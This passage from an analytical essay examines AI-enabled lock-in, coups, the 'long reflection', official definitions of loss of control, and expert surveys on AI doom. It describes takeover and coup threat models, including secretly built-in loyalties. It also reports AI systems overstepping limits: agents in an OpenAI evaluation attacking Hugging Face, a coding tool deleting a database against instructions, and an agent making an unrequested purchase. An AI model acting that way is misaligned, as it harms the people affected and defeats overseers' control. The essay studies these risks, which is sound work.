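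A regime could also prevent dissent by shaping the people who came later. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it, because most of them would be AI systems designed to do so. The regime might then need little surveillance. People could also change themselves. A religious zealot, for example, might alter his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. People would then have the power that worried Lewis over their future selves as well as their descendants.

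Foreign rivals are the hardest obstacle for AI to remove, because a loyal army at home leaves other countries' loyal armies in place. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest. Even if none pulled ahead, he thinks countries might protect their shares of power indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack, as it might between star systems. Either outcome would meet one of Assadi's conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future.

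*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post in a series about a book by MacAskill, objects that he treats technology as the cause of lock-in and ignores the institutions that sustain diversity. The objection is fair, because whether one power dominates the world is at least partly a political question. The same AI systems could be used to enforce one ideology everywhere or to protect many countries from one another.

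### Starting with ten years

A regime could secure a million years of power in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who are very likely to stay in power for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

After 17 such periods, each twice as long as the last, the regime would have lasted more than a million years. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each period (an invented figure), it would have about a 42% chance of lasting that long. If its risk of failure instead started at 5% and halved each period, its chance would be about 90%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the risk of failure falls from one period to the next or stays the same.

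Rulers might take the early steps without caring about the distant future. If AI made technology and politics change much faster, wars and revolutions that would otherwise happen over a century might happen within a few years. People in power would want more stability just to survive. If they could also live indefinitely, they would have selfish reasons to keep extending that stability.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value (a measure of how widely possible futures differ in value) by about a third. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering people. These estimates are his judgement, and many of the technologies he discusses do not exist.

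### Lock-in by agreement and by coup

Finnveden and colleagues consider what would happen if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create a lasting institution. AI could make such an agreement easier to keep. Two rival countries could design AI systems to enforce a compromise, and give those systems enough military power that neither country could break it. Each country would need to be able to check that the other's military AI systems would uphold the treaty.

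They might use this to ban weapons that could destroy civilization or to protect basic human rights, and most people today would probably welcome both. But "most of the world's powers" could mean a few governments, and an agreement among them might have very little support from their citizens. Even an agreement that every living person accepted would bind future generations who had no say in it, as constitutions do.

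A small group could also lock in its values without anyone else's agreement. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a few people seize power, even in an established democracy, because they would need much less help from soldiers and officials who might refuse.

Davidson and colleagues describe three main dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the army or government later uses. And a few people could have sole access to AI systems that are exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. To make coups harder, the researchers recommend rules against AI systems helping with them, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful systems more widely.

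People who seized power this way might not keep it. One commenter on the report argues that they would have to trust their AI systems, because they could not easily use other people to control those systems during the coup. If misaligned, the systems could take power for themselves, leaving no humans in control.

### Whether humanity keeps control if a few people have it

Suppose the AI systems remain loyal, and ten people decide the future of civilization. By Assadi's low standard, humanity would have chosen its future, because some humans chose it. But almost nobody would say the French people controlled France because Louis XIV was French. If humanity's control is a collective capacity to set goals, as Chin and colleagues suggest, then such a coup removes it even though some humans remain very powerful.

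This changes the verdict on the lock-in world under the potential-based reading. That world did not count as a loss, but the example treated the whole generation as a single decision-maker. If only ten people made the choice, everyone else in their generation would lose the chance to make it. Nearly everyone would also lose power within that generation, rather than in the next.

There are also reasons to expect a small group to choose worse. MacAskill argues that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to face anyone who disagrees with him. A dictator might still change his mind or give up power, so dictatorship doesn't necessarily lead to lock-in, but it makes lock-in more likely.

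Some people reply that a small group may have to act if nobody else can prevent a catastrophe. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* prefers that a competent worldwide collaboration manage the arrival of AGI, but argues that without one, the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it. It adds that committees tend to work badly. This argument may justify a small group stopping a catastrophe, but not deciding what people should value afterwards.

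### The dilemma between drift and lock-in

If people who value freedom refuse to lock anything in, they have to accept that their descendants' values could drift, as Hanson expects, and that those descendants might come to want things we would consider terrible. Preventing that drift requires some lasting power over later people.

Refusing to lock anything in might also just leave the opportunity to someone else. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will almost certainly enter one eventually. Even a 1% chance per century would add up to about 63% over ten thousand years. To keep the future open for that long, people would have to make lock-in very difficult and keep it that way.

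The proposed techniques for preventing drift do not solve this, because they can also prevent moral progress. Suppose a society in 1700 had stored its values and checked every later change against them. When people began to argue for ending slavery, the stored copies might have reported an error. Carlsmith would distinguish changes that the original people would accept after reflection from those they would not. But to use this test, an institution would have to let its copies consider new arguments, possibly including the ones it wanted to keep from them.

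A society can agree on something permanently without losing control. Finnveden and colleagues count a feature of society as locked in once its future has become highly predictable, even if people can still change it. By that definition, a society could lock in a ban on slavery by becoming so convinced of it that nobody ever wanted to reverse it, and its people would still be in control. If AI police would stop them from reversing the ban, they would have lost some control, although most of us would welcome that in this case.

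### Reflecting before deciding

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes postponing the decision. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Then, in a period he calls the long reflection, it would work out what it wants before doing anything that could settle the future. Ord suggests this period might last centuries or more, while MacAskill has spoken of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps of a million years.

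In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker objects that people would have to make many of the big decisions before the reflection begins. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, but whether to have one is among the questions the reflection is supposed to answer. The same is true of enhancing people's intelligence so they reason better, or extending their lives so they see the results.

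Someone would also have to enforce the pause. A group that settled the galaxy while everyone else was still debating might gain an enormous and permanent advantage. If others expected this, they would have a reason to leave sooner. Even if the chance of someone breaking the pause were only one in a thousand each year, a 10,000-year reflection would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold people back for so long.

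Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, adds that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such changes would take much more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war. People might also get used to a static world and come to prefer it. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small minority could keep it going forever, which would itself be a lock-in.

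This objection is strongest against a pause in nearly all change. Ord himself favours only the binding international rules needed to keep one or two countries from endangering everyone. A period of reflection could permit new cities, religions and technologies, and forbid only a few acts, such as launching ships to claim other star systems. That would need far less enforcement, but values could drift during it.

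The reflection might not work either. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that limits on physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress. Stocker doubts that there is one best way to live for philosophers to discover. For example, classical and Christian ideals have coexisted in Europe for two thousand years, and people still cannot fully follow both. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are currently too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, and that trying to correct those flaws might fail.

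A very short reflection would avoid some of these problems. Stocker cites an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ computations. A computer the size of a planet could do 10⁴² a second, so it could repeat all that thinking in about a millionth of a second. But people would first have to build the computer and decide whose questions it should answer. They would also have to trust the result, which brings back the problem of judging whether an AI system is wiser than we are.

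### Keeping options open for longer

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill also suggests a less demanding approach, which is to delay the events most likely to force civilization onto one path. Countries could put off decisions about who owns resources in space, prevent dictatorships from using AI to entrench themselves, and try to slow the fastest period of AI progress. They could also make any new global institutions explicitly temporary.

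He uses the word "viatopia" for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible version. It could also be busy and changing, as long as people were safe, could coordinate and had good ways to debate what to do next. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, explains the idea with MacAskill's metaphor of keeping molten glass from setting.

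But putting off every lasting agreement can mean missing good ones. Moorhouse argues in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* that some good deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a race to build advanced AI, after which the winner could take nearly everything. Both might gladly agree now to share the gains, but once one of them has won, it has much less reason to agree.

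Delay can also conflict with safety. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* notes that people often have to give up some future options to reduce existential risk, so they cannot wait until the world is safe to start thinking about values. For example, a treaty that gave one body control of all dangerous AI might prevent a disaster, but that body would be well placed to stay in charge.

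Temporary institutions have the same problem. An emergency government with a ten-year limit could use those ten years to secure another twenty. Jefferson's rule that laws should lapse has this weakness too, because an expiry date is hard to enforce if the people who must step down control the army. A temporary institution would be safer if the AI systems that enforced its decisions stopped obeying it on the expiry date, and if several independent groups could check beforehand that they would.

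### Locking in only the procedure

People could also fix how later generations make decisions, while leaving the decisions themselves to them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. AI systems could enforce this kind of precommitment by preventing coups and revolutions while still obeying the results of elections.

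But a procedure also favours some values over others. If the American founders had permanently fixed who could vote, most states would have excluded women and nearly all enslaved people. Later generations could have corrected this only if the procedure let existing voters admit new ones. So the procedure must be open to amendment, but then people could amend it badly. For example, a majority might vote to end elections. To prevent that, the founders would have to include at least one rule that no majority could change, as the German Basic Law does.

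The AI systems would also have to interpret the rules in situations the founders never imagined, such as deciding whether "one person, one vote" includes digital minds. They could ask stored copies of the founders, which would settle the matter but give the decision back to the first generation. If living voters decided instead, they would stay in charge but might depart from what the founders meant.

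Elections also mean little if the government can design the electorate, since a ruler could give every new citizen a strong preference for him and then win fair elections forever. A procedural lock-in would have to limit how far anyone could shape other people's values, and such a limit is itself a moral view. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's advice to favour open-minded and exploratory values if lock-in is unavoidable, but objects that he pays too little attention to individual conscience. A system could be open to exploring new ideas collectively and still leave little room for a person who refuses to go along.

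Even so, fixing a few procedures seems the most defensible of the three proposals. It needs lasting enforcement, but so does any plan that keeps someone else from taking over for good. The fixed part could be limited to bans on seizing permanent power, building weapons that could destroy civilization, and designing people to obey. Later generations could change everything else, even in ways that would horrify the people who wrote the rules.

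## What official definitions and expert surveys count as loss of control

A regime that used AI to fix its values permanently would need AI systems that always obeyed it. Official definitions of "loss of control" mostly cover the opposite problem, AI systems that obey nobody. Because they focus on control of AI systems and barely address control of the long-run future, they miss several of the cases described so far.

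### Definitions about AI systems

More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report defines loss of control as a situation where at least one general-purpose AI system, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, is running "outside of anyone's control" and getting control back would be impossible or extremely costly. Its glossary defines control as the ability to influence how a system behaves, including by stopping it. This definition of control is much narrower than that of Chin and colleagues, who consider people in control if they can set goals and reliably achieve them.

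In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), loss of control meant that there was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this left open whether the term covers cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 definition includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly", though the 2026 glossary still uses the older wording.

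Neither version of the definition requires anyone to die. An earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), notes that even an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the 2026 definition, adds that cases where regaining control is impossible will not always lead to extinction and could instead marginalise humanity completely and indefinitely.

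The European Union defines loss of control in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. The term covers risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the rest of the definition, which lists possible sources of the risk, such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes to its goals. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that providers must always assess.

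The EU definition doesn't require the loss to last. Stix and colleagues note that, read literally, it covers things that have already happened. An AI coding tool deleted a company's entire database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic" risk, which must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

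In a report for the research organisation RAND on emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences (as quoted by Chin and colleagues). Unlike the other two definitions, this one refers to consequences, which must be unintended.

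Some proposed laws define loss of control much more broadly. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes AI systems that operate beyond the scope their designers intended, which could describe a lot of ordinary software. Usage in other industries doesn't settle the meaning either. Stix and colleagues found that the term can refer to a skidding car, an aircraft that leaves its flight path or a missing radioactive source.

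### Passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues do recognize something like gradual disempowerment. In a footnote, they distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people lose control by relying heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. But their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, and they refer readers to a chapter on human autonomy for scenarios similar to the passive kind.

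That chapter is mostly about individuals. For example, it describes a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Bengio and colleagues mention that many small losses of autonomy could add up across a society until they cross some threshold, but they call this highly speculative. Their glossary also defines "collective autonomy" as a group's capacity to form shared goals and act on them. This is much closer to control of the future than their definition of control is, but they do not use it to define loss of control.

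*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control more broadly. It includes "passively ceding control" as well as AI systems fighting human control, provided there is no clear path to regaining it. It also notes that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Of the definitions here, this one comes closest to covering both gradual disempowerment and a handoff.

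### A scale of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wanted to distinguish minor failures from disasters. They reviewed 130 publications, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four existing definitions, and were able to estimate the economic cost of 12 of them. They then placed these 12 on scales of severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun).

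From this they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, based on a threshold that the US government used in 2011 to identify events of national importance. None of the 12 scenarios is this mild.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight scenarios belong here, including pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.
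- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. All four scenarios in this category end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary of the strict category at existential catastrophe, which they describe as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. Their scale could in principle include a future in which everyone survives but humanity can never regain control. But they leave human disempowerment out of the study because it is too uncertain. They also leave out good outcomes, so the scale would not include even a permanent handoff of control if it went well.

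Their measurements would not fit these cases well anyway. They use the same dollar figure for economic damage to measure both severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on a straight line and none can be mild but permanent. In the earlier example of relative disempowerment, people lose most of their influence but become five times richer, so a measure of economic damage would record no harm.

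Both scales are also logarithmic, running from $1 at 0 to $550 trillion at 100. Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, although the maximum is almost 400,000 times larger. Stix and colleagues call their graph experimental and acknowledge that economic impact may not be the best proxy. They also warn that extinction may be overrepresented among their 12 scenarios, because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

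The scale is useful for distinguishing a deleted database from a global disaster. But applying it to the future of humanity would require measuring persistence separately, for example by how long people would take to regain their influence.

### How the definitions judge the earlier cases

The table applies each definition as literally as possible. In the handoff case, the handoff is permanent and goes well, and in the lock-in case, a small group of people uses obedient AI systems to impose its values.

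| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code of Practice | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of farming | No | No | No | No |
| AI successors, such as ems | Only if nobody can control them | Only if people can't reliably direct or stop them | Only if oversight fails | Only if it causes measurable damage |
| Gradual disempowerment | Only as "passive" loss of control | Not while people can direct each model | Probably not | Outside the study |
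| Permanent handoff | Yes | Yes | No, because people intended it | Outside the study |
| Lock-in by a small group | Not while the group controls the AI | Not while the group controls the AI | No, because the group intended it | Not unless the AI also escapes control |

Farming is the easiest case because it involved no AI. These definitions therefore cannot help decide whether humanity has ever been in control of its future.

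Ems fit the definitions awkwardly. Bengio and colleagues define AI as machine-based systems that can do tasks which typically require human intelligence. Ems would qualify, since an em running on a computer could do all of those tasks. But whether they are out of control depends on if they are considered individually or as a group. In Hanson's world, an employer can direct each em and switch it off, but nobody can direct the competition that keeps ems' wages so low.

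Gradual disempowerment raises the same problem. Most people could lose their influence while every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, and a definition applied to one AI system at a time will usually not cover this. The EU's wording might eventually apply if people depended on a model so completely that they could not shut it down without cutting off their own food supply, but by then they would already have lost most of their influence.

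Less intuitively, a permanent handoff counts as loss of control under both definitions, even if people chose it and are delighted with the result. Once people have given AI systems the power to run civilization and cannot take it back, those systems are outside anyone's control, and nobody can modify them or shut them down. Bengio and colleagues' discussion of why AI systems might undermine human control includes the possibility that someone directs them to do so because that person believes less human control would be better. This weakens the objection that their definition doesn't cover control that humans gave away.

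Under these definitions, lock-in can start to count as loss of control at a strange moment. While the ten people who seized power are alive and can still give their AI systems orders, the systems are under someone's control. If these founders have arranged for the systems to enforce the same rules forever, no one controls the systems once the last founder dies. Yet the systems behave just as they did the day before, and everyone outside the group lost their power long ago.

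None of the definitions exactly matches any of the three readings. Like the potential-based reading, the 2026 report's definition requires a loss that people can't easily reverse, but the loss is of control over AI systems. Somani and colleagues, like Stix and colleagues, focus more on the damage, which is closer to the outcome-based reading. The EU definition describes people losing an ability they once had, so it partly resembles the generation-relative reading, but it doesn't compare generations.

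### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI systems without humanity losing control of its future. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

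This incident fits the EU's wording, since for several days OpenAI was not reliably directing its own models. It also fits most of Somani and colleagues' definition, because oversight failed to constrain autonomous systems, though people could disagree about whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic. It was not loss of control by the 2026 report's definition, because OpenAI could regain control without extreme cost. It would be a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale if the damage stayed below $1.4 billion.

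The incident was not a loss of control of the future on any of the three readings. Later generations have as much power to choose as they would have had anyway. It is still informative about the risk, because OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents, and people can only use an off switch if they know there is something to switch off. Stix and colleagues suggest that some minor failures may be early warnings of much larger ones.

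### What AI researchers were asked

The numbers people quote for how likely AI is to end badly often come from surveys. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, so the 2023 results are best treated as a record of what researchers thought then.

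The questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts put three versions to different groups of respondents:

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
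| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. If nine people say 5% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%. Quoting only the mean can make a typical researcher sound more worried than they are, but the median alone hides how worried the minority is.

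The median answer to the second question was twice as high as the median answer to the first. Logically, the second probability can't be higher, because inability to control AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the two questions, which could explain part of the difference, but mentioning a specific cause probably also made the danger easier to imagine. If a few words can double the median, it is risky to read much into a difference of five percentage points between two surveys.

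A more serious problem for this question is that the survey joins extinction and disempowerment with "or". Someone who answers 10% might be thinking only of extinction, only of disempowerment, or of some mixture. The survey therefore cannot show how likely researchers thought it was that humanity would lose control of its future and survive. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this by treating extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, and they note that permanent disempowerment could happen even while people survive and prosper.

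Respondents also had to decide what "similarly severe" means. Someone who thinks a future where everyone lives in luxury but no human decision ever matters again is as bad as extinction could give a much higher answer than someone who disagrees, even if both expect exactly the same things to happen.

### Bensinger's question about the value of the future

In 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 responded. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", for either of two reasons.

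When the cause was too little technical AI safety research, the median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. When the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

This is close to the outcome-based reading, except that respondents could judge value by any standard, not only by what people alive now care about. The future could lose most of its value without anyone dying or losing power. But the wording about unintended behaviour excludes bad futures in which AI systems do exactly what their users want. That leaves out much of gradual disempowerment, as well as a dictator who uses obedient AI to impose terrible values.

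Bensinger's medians are several times higher than the 5% that AI Impacts found. The surveys' different definitions may explain some of the gap, since a future can lose most of its value in many ways that fall short of extinction or equally severe disempowerment. People who choose to work on AI risk are also likely to be more worried about it than other AI researchers. Because the surveys differ in both questions and respondents, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

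### Christiano's separate estimates

In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave separate probabilities for outcomes that people often treat as the same, which makes the effect of a definition easier to see. By "powerful AI" he meant AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
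| AI takes over, whether humans or other AI systems built it | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The takeover figure is the sum of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter AI that those systems build later. The figure for deaths is the sum of 11% from an AI takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. So if AI does take over, he gives even odds that most humans survive that period.

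His figure of 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Most people die in only 20% of the 46%, so Christiano thought humanity was more likely to damage its future irreversibly with most people still alive (26%) than with most people dead (20%).

Of these estimates, this is the clearest numerical answer to whether humanity could lose the future without going extinct, but it is only one person's opinion from 2023. The 26% also combines different kinds of loss. In an AI takeover, humans lose control to AI systems, whereas people could make an unwise commitment while fully in charge of their AI systems. An unwise commitment is a loss on the outcome-based reading but perhaps not on the potential-based one, since people may have had their chance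 to steer the future and used it badly.

Christiano warned that his figures had about half a significant figure of precision, and that on different days he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question. That range is wider than the gap between his estimates for deaths and for irreversible damage. The comparison between outcomes is probably more reliable than any of the percentages, because he made the estimates together.

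### Duvenaud's two estimates

Duvenaud gave a much higher number when Wiblin interviewed him in August 2025. The written summary of the interview puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80% and explains doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values. In the conversation, Duvenaud described it slightly differently, as a world where almost everything he personally values has been destroyed.

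People need not be literally dead in such a world. He imagines, for example, that someone might have forced them to become poor-quality computer copies that nobody ever runs. The forces in charge of civilization would also no longer aim at anything he considers valuable. He thinks competition leads to this outcome by default, because every kind of animal has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die out.

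Wiblin then asked how much lower the number would be if Duvenaud saw good in a future full of intelligent beings competing and doing things he doesn't find beautiful. Duvenaud answered that the number would fall to only about 5% or 10%. The remaining danger would be that a single stable power took over and got its values mostly wrong.

He expected the same things to happen in both answers and changed only what he would count as good, but his probability of doom fell by at least 60 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence that definitions matter than any comparison between surveys, because the same person gave both numbers within a few minutes.

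It also shows how much of Duvenaud's disagreement with Hanson is about values. Both expect competition to produce successors very different from people today. Duvenaud says it would be "really cool" if those successors had wonderful lives, but he would still almost consider it doom if he, his family and most of humanity had died along the way. Someone who regards the successors as humanity's descendants could accept Duvenaud's entire forecast and still give the lower number.

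Definitions explain less of the gap between Duvenaud's and Christiano's estimates. Both estimates include some futures in which people survive and some that involve no AI takeover. Duvenaud's deadline is 2100, while Christiano's is 10 years after powerful AI arrives. The rest of the gap presumably comes from disagreement about the effects of competition, different views of which outcomes are bad, and the imprecision of both estimates.

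### One forecast, several answers

An invented example shows how much wording can affect answers. Suppose a person assigns a 60% chance to futures in which humanity keeps control and things go reasonably well, and divides the remaining 40% among five other outcomes. We can then work out her answers to four different questions.

| Outcome | Chance | Do most people die? | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | Much less value because AI did not do as intended? | AI permanently outside anyone's control? |
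|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI seizes power and leaves people very little | 6% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People become rich but permanently powerless | 20% | No | Depends on "similarly severe" | No | Depends on whether passive loss counts |
| People choose a permanent handoff, which goes well | 5% | No | Depends on "similarly severe" | No | Yes |
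| A small group locks in bad values with obedient AI | 5% | No | No | No | No |
| **Her answer** | | **4%** | **10% to 35%** | **10%** | **15% to 35%** |

She could honestly give any answer from 4% to 35% without changing her forecast of any event. The lock-in case doesn't count under any of the four questions, although most people would consider it a terrible way for nearly everyone to lose control of the future. It would count if someone asked, as Christiano did, about irreversible damage to the future from any cause.

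The 20% for rich but powerless people has the largest effect on her answers. The official definitions also differ on whether this outcome, the relative disempowerment described earlier, counts as loss of control. A survey that lets respondents decide may therefore mostly measure how they interpreted the question.

### What the surveys cannot show

None of these surveys or estimates used the generation-relative reading. A survey designer using it might ask researchers for the probability that people in 2100 will have less power to choose what comes next than people have now. Some researchers who think extinction is very unlikely might still put that probability quite high.

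Respondents may also be poor forecasters. Researchers can publish on machine learning without any special knowledge of politics or history, but most of the scenarios in which people survive depend heavily on both. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and they might differ from the rest. The 2024 *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* says that expert opinion can offer some guidance where research on the risk is limited, but cannot replace that research.

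Nobody can check the answers against a record of similar events, either. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about a fifth of such days. But there has been no previous transition to advanced AI, and it could take centuries to learn whether a predicted permanent disempowerment was in fact permanent.

Better questions would at least make the answers easier to compare. A survey could ask separately whether most people will be alive, how much influence they will have, and whether they could regain any influence they had lost. It could then ask how good the future would be in each case. Readers could combine the answers according to their own definition of losing control, instead of guessing which one the respondents had in mind.
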